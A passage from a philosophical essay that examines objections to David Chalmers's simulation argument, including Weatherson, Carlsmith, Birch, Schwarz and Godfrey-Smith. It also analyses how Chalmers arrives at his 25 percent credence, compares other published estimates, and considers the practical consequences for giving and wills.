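Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, resists indifference even as a default. He argues that Elga confuses uncertainty with risk, because having no idea who you are differs from knowing that the odds are even. He therefore thinks a person might reasonably have no precise credence in being a duplicate. He also describes a woman with infinitely many duplicates, each with a hidden serial number. Under indifference, she must give every number a credence of zero, although she is certain that she has one of them. This violates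 the standard axiom that the probabilities of a countable list of exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Chalmers can avoid the problem in a finite universe, but in an infinite one he needs a way to define the fraction of sims, such as the limit that Bostrom proposes.

### Evidence that sims lack

Weatherson's 2003 paper also questions whether sims and nonsims have the same evidence. Many philosophers are externalists about evidence, meaning they think our evidence includes things outside our minds. On this view, a person who sees a wooden desk has evidence that a sim in the same state of mind lacks, because the sim sees at best a simulated desk. So most beings with our experiences might be sims even though most beings with our *evidence* are not. Christopher Peacocke makes a related argument, to which Chalmers replies. Peacocke holds that we can know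 something is a cube by seeing it, and that we can know by philosophical reflection that there are no cubes in a simulation. If so, we can know that we are not in a simulation.

Chalmers could answer that simulated desks and cubes are real, but he doesn't want to assume simulation realism at this stage. Instead he uses an analogy with zoos. Suppose you know that only one in ten zoo zebras is a live animal and the rest are perfect holograms. Even if you happen to be looking at a live one, you shouldn't be confident that it is real on the grounds that you have a real zebra as evidence. You should be 90 percent confident that it is a hologram. The same is true if you know that all the zoo zebras in nine out of ten countries are holograms, and nothing suggests that your country is special. Chalmers then replaces countries with worlds and zebras with tables. If all the apparent tables in nine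 out of ten worlds are simulated, we should be 90 percent confident that ours are too.

Most externalists can accept this, since they agree that other information can defeat the evidence of our senses. Chalmers mentions one exception, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who holds that knowledge can survive such defeat. On her view, a person looking at a real zebra might still know that it is one but would be unreasonable to believe it. The zoo comparison therefore gives good support to premise 2, which is about reasonable credence, but less to the claim that most humanlike beings *are* sims. A visitor can learn about the holograms from a zookeeper, whereas we have to estimate the number of sims by studying a world that may be simulated.

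### The sims we create

If we create a trillion sims, we seem to know that we aren't any of them, because nobody creates themselves. Bostrom disagrees if the sims are perfect copies who also experience creating a trillion sims. He thinks the creator should then become confident of being one of the copies. Elga takes the same view of a case in which Dr. Evil fills his battlestation with brains in vats that share his experiences. Dr. Evil remembers making them, but he should trust this memory only as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, not as proof that *he* is Dr. Evil. Elga is uncomfortable with one result. Dr. Evil could protect himself by making hundreds of brains that he will torture if they surrender, the defenders could respond with thousands of duplicates, and the fate of the Earth would depend on who made more.

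Chalmers doesn't rely on this reasoning. Many philosophers think the original has reason to believe he is the original. Besides, most sims would differ from their creators. If I remember creating sims and none of them has such a memory, I am not one of them. Thomas likewise warns against assuming that discovering many running simulations would raise the odds that we are in one.

Chalmers solves this by leaving our own sims, and any sims they create, out of the count. He calls the remaining humanlike beings "exogenous" and restates both premises in terms of them: without sim blockers, most exogenous humanlike beings are sims, and if most of them are sims, we probably are too. This rescues premise 2 but makes premise 1 easier to block. If we are the only humanlike nonsims in the universe, all the sims are ours, so none of them are counted, however many we make.

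The physicist Max Tegmark objects that the argument depends on the universe where the simulation is running, "about which you know essentially nothing", and that the computers in our universe are irrelevant. Chalmers concedes that this may be a problem for the first-person version of the argument. But his own argument concerns what humanlike beings in general can do, and he uses our world only as evidence about that. He adds that if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains ours.

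### The books on the shelf

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) asks whether adding many future simulations to our ordinary picture of the world really leaves us unsure of our place in it. In one of his cases, a human wakes up in a white room and learns that rooms like this hold nine sims and one nonsim, and that the sims are all squid-people with tentacles. Although most of these beings are sims, anyone with human arms should be nearly certain of being the nonsim.

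He then considers cases closer to ours. Suppose humans are the only intelligent species in the universe and our descendants will run vast numbers of simulations, but a strict law allows them to simulate only squid-people. We still seem able to tell that we are not sims. Now suppose our descendants simulate the twenty-first century as accurately as they can, but have no record of which books were on Carlsmith's shelves. When he draws a map of this world, he starts with what he can see, including the books, and adds the simulations later. No sim on the map sees exactly those books, so he can find himself among the nonsims, just as the human in the white room can.

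The two cases differ under Chalmers's definitions, because squid-people are not humanlike and an ordinary set of books is not a nonsim sign. But on this map, the books separate nonsims from sims as reliably as human arms do.

Carlsmith doesn't think his books prove he is a nonsim. He imagines a scientist in a scanning room who plans to press a button that will create nine sims with exactly her experiences. He thinks she should be about 90 percent confident that she is already one of the nine. If the scanner can't reproduce the random specks of light in her visual field, it would be silly for her to point to one speck and declare herself the original. It would be just as odd for her to change her mind completely because a student sent her a note saying that the scanner now copies the specks. Carlsmith thinks that books are like the specks, and that we should treat the squid-people the same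 way.

His repair begins with the credences we should have before observing anything. Take a world with one unsimulated twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and suppose that a particular shelf of books will appear in exactly one of the ten. The books are no likelier to appear in the unsimulated century than in any given simulation, so this world has ten equally likely versions, and the owner of the books is a nonsim in only one. Seeing the books doesn't rule out any of the ten, so the owner should give being a nonsim a credence of 10 percent, supposing the world is of this kind. The versions don't have to be equally likely. If there were a thousand simulations, and the version with the shelf in the unsimulated century were ten times as likely as each of the others, the owner would still be a hundred times as likely to be a sim as a nonsim.

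This argument supports premise 2 and the judgement, which Weatherson questioned, that a stubbed toe is irrelevant to whether someone is a sim. It also applies more widely than Chalmers intended. A world where humans simulate squid-people, who wrongly think they will simulate some third species, seems about as likely in advance as a world where another species simulates humans, who wrongly think they will simulate squid-people. Sims that Chalmers leaves out of the count can therefore still give us reason to suspect that we are sims.

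Carlsmith has no exact rule for deciding which worlds are similar enough to deserve similar credences. Rules of this kind often depend on how we describe the possibilities. For example, if a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, spreading our credence evenly over side lengths gives a 1/2 chance that a cube's side is under half a foot, but spreading it evenly over face areas gives a 1/4 chance.

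Comparing worlds with different numbers of observers causes more trouble. Suppose one possible world has no sims, and another has an immense number of sims who all *seem* to live in a world without sims. Unless we consider the second world immensely less likely, we should be almost certain that we are sims, regardless of our scientific evidence about computers or extinction. Carlsmith says we can avoid this conclusion by comparing only worlds with equal numbers of observers, but he remains wary of the whole approach.

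### Does the conclusion undermine the evidence?

Birch accuses Bostrom of "selective scepticism". Bostrom relies on physics to estimate how powerful computers could become. But to apply the indifference principle, he has to assume that our evidence doesn't even support the claim that we have physical hands, since such evidence would count against our being pure sims. Our evidence about our hands seems at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computation.

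One reply, a version of which Chalmers gives, is that we are probably sims whether or not our evidence about computing power is badly misleading. Birch tests this kind of reply by changing the DNA example. Someone hears that 60 percent of people carry the sequence, but also that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If this person is a carrier, the true figure could be anything, so any reason to trust the 60 percent figure is also a reason to think that they are a non-carrier. They therefore need not be at least 60 percent confident of being a carrier. Chalmers's reply has a similar weakness. If simulators often mislead sims about computing, then accurate evidence about computing is a reason to think that we are nonsims.

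Birch also denies that computers at least as powerful as the ones around us must be possible in the simulators' world. Simulators could make a sim believe in powerful computers by giving it the right experiences, without simulating the computers themselves. This weakens Chalmers's answer to Tegmark, because our world may only appear able to support simulations. Birch accepts that Bostrom's argument would work if we had reason to think that sims and nonsims are equally well informed about the limits of computation, but he sees no such reason. Sims in accurate simulations of the simulators' own past might be equally well informed, because the simulated physics would be accurate too, but simulators could have many other aims.

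Birch's worry about computing weakens premise 2 less than it weakens the case against sim blockers. Premise 2 starts by supposing that most humanlike beings are sims, and what follows from that doesn't depend on how we might discover it. But if our physics is a poor guide to the simulators' world, we have less reason to dismiss the blocker that sims need too much computing power.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz puts the fault in premise 2 itself. Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, compares sims with Boltzmann brains, which are short-lived brains that form by chance from randomly moving matter. Some physical theories predict that, in an infinite space, infinitely many of them will have experiences just like ours. By the indifference principle, we should then be confident that we are Boltzmann brains. But our physical knowledge includes the fact that we live on a planet,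 which is false if we are Boltzmann brains. Writing "Physics" for what we take ourselves to know about the physical world, and "Boltzmann" for the hypothesis that we are Boltzmann brains, we have

$$P(\text{Boltzmann} \mid \text{Physics}) \times P(\text{Physics}) = P(\text{Physics} \mid \text{Boltzmann}) \times P(\text{Boltzmann}) = 0$$

If the first factor is high, P(Physics) has to be zero. So we must give up either our physics or the indifference principle, and Schwarz gives up the principle. He thinks rationality requires us to give negligible credence to scenarios in which our experiences deceive us, even when those scenarios exist alongside ordinary ones in the same world. He rejects premise 2 for the same reason.

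Chalmers agrees that we can't stably believe we are Boltzmann brains, because anyone who believed it would have to distrust the physics that led to the belief. He denies that the simulation hypothesis has this problem. If simulation realism is true, the people in a typical simulation perceive real objects, and their memories and scientific theories are mostly accurate. They can therefore accept that they are sims and still trust the evidence that persuaded them.

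Schwarz is not convinced by simulation realism. Even if it is true, he replies, our methods might be reliable about what exists, such as tables and trees, but unreliable about what doesn't, because they would have missed an entire layer of reality outside the simulation. He compares this layer to undetectable angels made of ectoplasm in the café where he is sitting, which he can't rule out but doesn't take seriously. He grants that Chalmers might count a restricted indifference principle among our empirical methods, in which case those methods would reveal the extra layer. He concludes that belief in the simulation hypothesis may not be incoherent, but he still finds it implausible.

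The hidden layer is a good reason to doubt that the universe is full of sims, but a weaker reason to reject premise 2. If most humanlike beings are sims, the universe contains both simulated and unsimulated layers whichever layer we are in, so placing ourselves outside the simulations doesn't make it any simpler. Elga likewise accepts a default bias against sceptical hypotheses about what the world contains, but not against hypotheses about which of its inhabitants we are. To reject premise 2, Schwarz has to extend the bias to our own place in the world, so that a person who knows that sims outnumber nonsims by a billion to one could still presume to be a nonsim. Chalmers, for his part, wanted to make the simulation argument without assuming simulation realism, but his reply relies on that assumption to separate sims from Boltzmann brains. A reader who thinks that life in a simulation is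 mostly illusion can accept his diagnosis of Boltzmann brains and apply it to sims as well.

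## How Chalmers reaches 25 percent, and why others differ

The conclusion "if there are no sim blockers, then we are probably sims" is conditional, so to estimate how likely we are to be sims, someone has to estimate the chance that there are no blockers. Chalmers does this near the end of chapter 5 of *Reality+*, and puts the chance that we are in a simulation at "at least 25 percent or so". Godfrey-Smith cites page 100 for these words, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, cites page 101.

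### The calculation

Chalmers explains his reasoning in the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), a podcast interview from the month the book came out. He is more than 50 percent confident that conscious humanlike sims are possible, and more than 50 percent confident that, if they are, civilizations will create many of them, since only some civilizations need to eventually create a great number. He assumes the two figures are "roughly independent" and multiplies them to get 25 percent. If there are that many sims, we are probably among them, so his credence that we are sims is roughly 25 percent or more.

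The multiplication doesn't need the independence assumption. Let P be "conscious humanlike sims are possible" and M be "most humanlike beings are sims". M can be true only if P is, so

$$Cr(M) = Cr(P) \times Cr(M \mid P)$$

Chalmers asks how likely civilizations are to create many sims *if* sims are possible, so his answer is already the conditional credence that the formula requires.

Independence would matter if both figures were unconditional. When two claims each have a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that both are true can be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent, and small changes of wording produce both extremes here. Suppose someone gives 50 percent to "sims are possible" and 50 percent to "civilizations will create many sims". The second claim can't be true without the first, so the chance that both are true is 50 percent. Now suppose the second claim is instead "either sims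 are impossible or civilizations will create many", which is how logic textbooks usually read an "if" sentence, and it also gets 50 percent. The chance that sims are impossible is already 50 percent, which leaves no chance that civilizations create many sims.

Anyone making this estimate therefore has to assume that conscious sims are possible and then ask how likely they are to outnumber nonsims. If they are possible, simulators have an ethical reason for restraint that they wouldn't have if sims felt nothing. The estimate also has to allow for humanlike robots, which Chalmers leaves out in the podcast when he asks only whether there will be "many" sims.

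Chalmers says "at least" because he puts both figures above 50 percent. If both were 60 percent, the result would be 36 percent. Two equal figures would each have to be above about 71 percent to make it more likely than not that most humanlike beings are sims. Chalmers can therefore think that sims are probably possible, and that if they are, civilizations would probably create many of them, without thinking that we are probably sims.

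Worlds with sim blockers can also add a little to the total, because the rule in the *Online Appendices for Reality+* uses the *expected* fraction of humanlike beings who are sims. A world with one sim for every nine nonsims has a sim blocker, but a tenth of its humanlike beings are still sims. Suppose we give 50 percent to sims being impossible, 25 percent to worlds where they are possible but make up a tenth of humanlike beings on average, and 25 percent to worlds where they make up 99 percent. Our credence that we are sims should then be

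$$(0.50 \times 0) + (0.25 \times 0.10) + (0.25 \times 0.99) = 0.2725$$

If sims and nonsims were equally numerous in the middle group of worlds, the total would be about 37 percent.

### Counting the blockers separately

Chalmers gets 25 percent by sorting the blockers into two groups. He could instead have estimated the probability of each blocker and calculated the chance that none of them holds. The table shows this chance for different numbers of blockers, assuming they are independent and equally likely.

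| Probability of each blocker | Two blockers | Six blockers | Eight blockers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 53% | 43% |
| 20% | 64% | 26% | 17% |
| 30% | 49% | 12% | 6% |

If each of six blockers has a modest 30 percent probability, the chance that there are none is only 12 percent. A person who considers the six blockers from the *Précis* one at a time could therefore easily reach a lower figure than Chalmers without any evidence that Chalmers lacks.

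If our estimates are consistent, both methods give the same answer, so we can use each to check the other. The chance that neither intelligence nor consciousness rules out sims is 50 percent if each of those two blockers has a probability of about 29 percent. The chance that none of the other four blockers holds is 50 percent if each has a probability of only about 16 percent. Anyone who thinks 16 percent is too low for extinction, lack of interest, ethical restraint and computing costs should lower Chalmers's estimate of the chance that civilizations will create many sims.

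The blockers probably aren't independent, though. If six blockers each have a 10 percent chance, the chance that there are none could be as low as 40 percent, if no two ever occur together, or as high as 90 percent, if they always all occur together. Some probably tend to occur together. For example, if sims need a lot of computing power, fewer civilizations will want to make them. This kind of overlap raises the chance that there are no blockers.

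### Other figures

Chalmers has given several figures. In a 2007 interview on Bloggingheads, he said 20 percent. At the American Museum of Natural History's *2016 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, the host asked each panellist for a number and Chalmers said 42 percent. The audience laughed, and he was probably joking about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which 42 is the answer to everything.

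In Farsight's *On Consciousness in Silicon Systems*, Chalmers puts the probability that we are living in a simulation at 10 percent. The article appeared at least several months after the book, since its illustration was made with Midjourney, which opened to the public in July 2022. Chalmers doesn't explain the lower figure, and it is incompatible with his earlier estimates, because two figures above 50 percent multiply to more than 25 percent. To reach 10 percent, he would have to think, for instance, that sims have a 50 percent chance of being possible but only a 20 percent chance of outnumbering nonsims if they are possible. In Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, he says that it is hard to give the hypothesis a probability and that he wouldn't call it necessarily likely. The 25 percent is best read as the product of two rough guesses, and Chalmers says in the podcast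 that there is a lot of room for the numbers to go wrong.

Bostrom's early figures also vary. His 2003 paper suggests dividing our credence roughly evenly among his three options, which gives the simulation hypothesis about a third. In *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch*, Tierney (2007) reports that Bostrom put the chance at 20 percent but called this only a "gut feeling." The two figures would be consistent if Bostrom had 60 percent confidence in his assumptions about consciousness and computing and divided that 60 percent evenly among the three options. But since he described the 20 percent as a gut feeling, he probably didn't calculate it this way.

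Dividing credence evenly makes the answer depend on how many options there are. The simulation hypothesis gets a third if it is one of three options, but only 14 percent if the alternatives are Chalmers's six blockers. In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom says only that the hypothesis has a "substantial probability". He tends to avoid numbers, partly because they could suggest a precision he doesn't have. He adds that people who accept his argument often find it obvious which of the three options is true but disagree about which one, and that many of them are overconfident.

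The other panellists in 2016 mostly gave lower figures. Max Tegmark said 17 percent, the physicist James Gates said 1 percent, and the physicist Lisa Randall said "effectively zero". Another physicist, Zohreh Davoudi, declined to answer. Randall objected that the statistical argument doesn't rest on well-defined probabilities, and she couldn't see why a more advanced species would bother to simulate us. Tegmark replied that the simulators might be simulating physics, with us as a by-product. Space.com's report, *Is the Universe a Simulation?*, notes that the panel's estimates were slightly higher than their guesses just before the debate.

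Schwarz instead rejects premise 2. He has no strong view about how many sims there are, so he could accept a 25 percent chance that there are no blockers and still think it highly improbable that he is a sim. He also argues that his experiences are rich and coherent, whereas most programs that generate simulated people would give them poorer and more chaotic ones. Chalmers's definition of "humanlike" already excludes such sims. But if Schwarz is right about them, there is reason to expect fewer humanlike sims, and so to doubt that humanlike sims outnumber nonsims.

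### Ten percent times ten percent

Schwitzgebel puts his credence at about 0.1 to 1 percent, which he considers high enough to be concerned about. In his 2024 reply to critics, Chalmers tries to persuade Godfrey-Smith to accept a figure at the top of that range. He argues that even a sceptic should give at least 10 percent to conscious humanlike sims being possible and 10 percent to nonsims creating many of them. If the two are independent, there is a 1 percent chance that most humanlike beings are sims, which Chalmers says is enough to take the simulation hypothesis seriously.

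In his rejoinder, Godfrey-Smith accepts 10 percent for the possibility of roughly humanlike experience in a simulation. He rejects the other 10 percent and says that even 1 percent would be too high. Simulators would have to create many billions of people in enough detail to include all their hot showers, skateboard crashes and lungfuls of smoke, which he calls "extremely unlikely". His credence that most humanlike beings are sims must therefore be below 0.1 percent, less than a tenth of what Chalmers offered him.

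Godfrey-Smith can't get a figure this low from doubts about motives alone, because a few eager civilizations could make enough sims if sims were easy to make. He must therefore be very confident that detailed simulations are hard to make on this scale, even if conscious sims are possible. That confidence is hard to justify, because it's uncertain how much computing power a convincing environment needs. But Chalmers doesn't argue for his second 10 percent either. He picked it as a low figure that a sceptic should be able to accept.

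Godfrey-Smith also thinks the simulation hypothesis is improbable to begin with. In a talk on the book, he says that its truth would be very surprising even if simulated tables and chairs are real, because powerful hidden agents would be observing and controlling our lives (Godfrey-Smith 2023).

### From a credence to "we cannot know"

Chalmers's main argument doesn't depend on the 25 percent estimate. In the *Précis*, he says that we should give the simulation hypothesis a "non-negligible probability", and that we therefore can't know that we are not in a simulation. The philosopher Yuval Avnur, who reviewed Chalmers's book in 2022, likewise says that readers can reject the estimate and still accept that conclusion.

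This step assumes that if we should give a hypothesis a non-negligible credence, we don't know that it is false. The assumption is hard to deny when the credence is 25 percent. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a train strike doesn't know that their train will run. The assumption is much less clear at 0.1 percent. Most of us would say that we know where our parked car is, despite a small chance that someone has stolen it. Yet many people would deny that they know their lottery ticket will lose, even though its chance of winning is far smaller, and philosophers disagree about how to explain the difference. A critic whose credence is as low as Godfrey-Smith's could therefore claim to know that we are not sims, so this step depends on how high the credence is, not just on whether it is non-negligible.

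The size of the probability also matters to Chalmers's reply to contextualists, who hold that the standards for knowledge are stricter in philosophical discussion than in ordinary life. In a 2020 survey of philosophers he cites in the appendices, 11 percent chose contextualism as the strongest response to scepticism about the external world. A contextualist can say that "I know I'm not in a simulation" is true in a café and false in a seminar. Chalmers replies that the simulation argument makes the sentence false even by everyday standards. His reply is plausible if the chance of being a sim is one in four, but not if it is one in several thousand.

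Another 19 percent chose epistemic externalism, the view that a belief can be knowledge if it comes from a reliable method, even if the believer can't show that it is reliable. An externalist could say that nonsims know they are nonsims. Chalmers answers with his zoo example. But the visitor in that example knows that most of the zebras are holograms, while someone who thinks sims are very unlikely has had no such warning.

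Chalmers also argues in the podcast, without relying on a probability, that we can never prove we are not in a simulation, because any evidence against it could be simulated. This is close to Descartes's evil demon argument, and many philosophers reply that knowledge doesn't require proof. The 25 percent estimate helps Chalmers because it gives those philosophers a reason for doubt that they would recognize in everyday life.

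### Charity, voting and wills

Godfrey-Smith thinks a 25 percent credence should change what people do, especially when they get little feedback on the results, as in voting, giving to charity and writing a will. He asks whether it would make sense to give money to protect places the donor will never visit. He says the answer probably depends on how the 25 percent is split between different kinds of simulation.

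If the simulators run the whole planet in detail, simulation realism implies that a distant forest is real and worth protecting. But in the 2016 debate, Chalmers described a "just-in-time" simulation, in which the simulators create only as much of the world as they need. They might have started with him in Australia and added New York when he moved there. In such a simulation, a forest that nobody visits might be little more than a satellite picture.

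Suppose a donor has a 25 percent credence in being a sim and thinks half of the possible simulations leave the forest out. Then there is a 12.5 percent chance that the donation protects nothing. That could change the donor's mind if another charity were almost as good and helped people nearby. With a 1 percent credence, the chance is only 0.5 percent, which would rarely affect the decision.

Schwitzgebel argues that if we are sims, there is a substantial chance that we are in a small simulation, such as one that contains only one city, began ten years ago, or will end in a few minutes. Chalmers points out that large simulations contain more people. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with an example in which simulators make a million one-person simulations and one simulation of a billion people, so a randomly chosen sim is a thousand times as likely to be in the large one. He accepts this reasoning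 but replies that large simulations may require so many resources that they are very rare. Our own planet-sized simulations, such as climate models, don't include individual people. At the sizes in his example, though, most sims would be in small simulations only if these outnumbered large ones by more than a billion to one.

Chalmers says in the podcast that his everyday attitude to the world hasn't changed much. He compares the simulation hypothesis to quantum mechanics, which is just as mind-boggling but which most people ignore in daily life. Life after death does now seem less far-fetched to him, he says, since simulators might move our code to another level of reality when we die. But these remarks describe how Chalmers feels and don't address Godfrey-Smith's question of how someone with a 25 percent credence *should* act. The comparison with quantum mechanics doesn't answer the question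 about the forest, because quantum mechanics gives us no reason to doubt that the forest exists.

Bostrom comes closer to an answer when he says in the FAQ that if we are in a simulation, we should behave roughly as we would otherwise, for example by brushing our teeth and being kind to others. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that sims should try to be interesting, so that the simulators keep them around. Bostrom thinks that considerations like Hanson's are weak and that others partly cancel them out. Tierney mentions an opposing consideration, that the simulators might lose interest once the inhabitants work out that they are simulated.

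We know so little about what simulators want that guesses about how to please them may well cancel out. The doubt about whether the forest exists is harder to cancel, because the possibility that a distant place doesn't exist lowers the expected value of protecting it, and no obvious possibility raises that value by a similar amount. A person with a 25 percent credence in being a sim should therefore give somewhat less weight to distant places and the far future, unless they are confident that most simulations are large and long-lasting.
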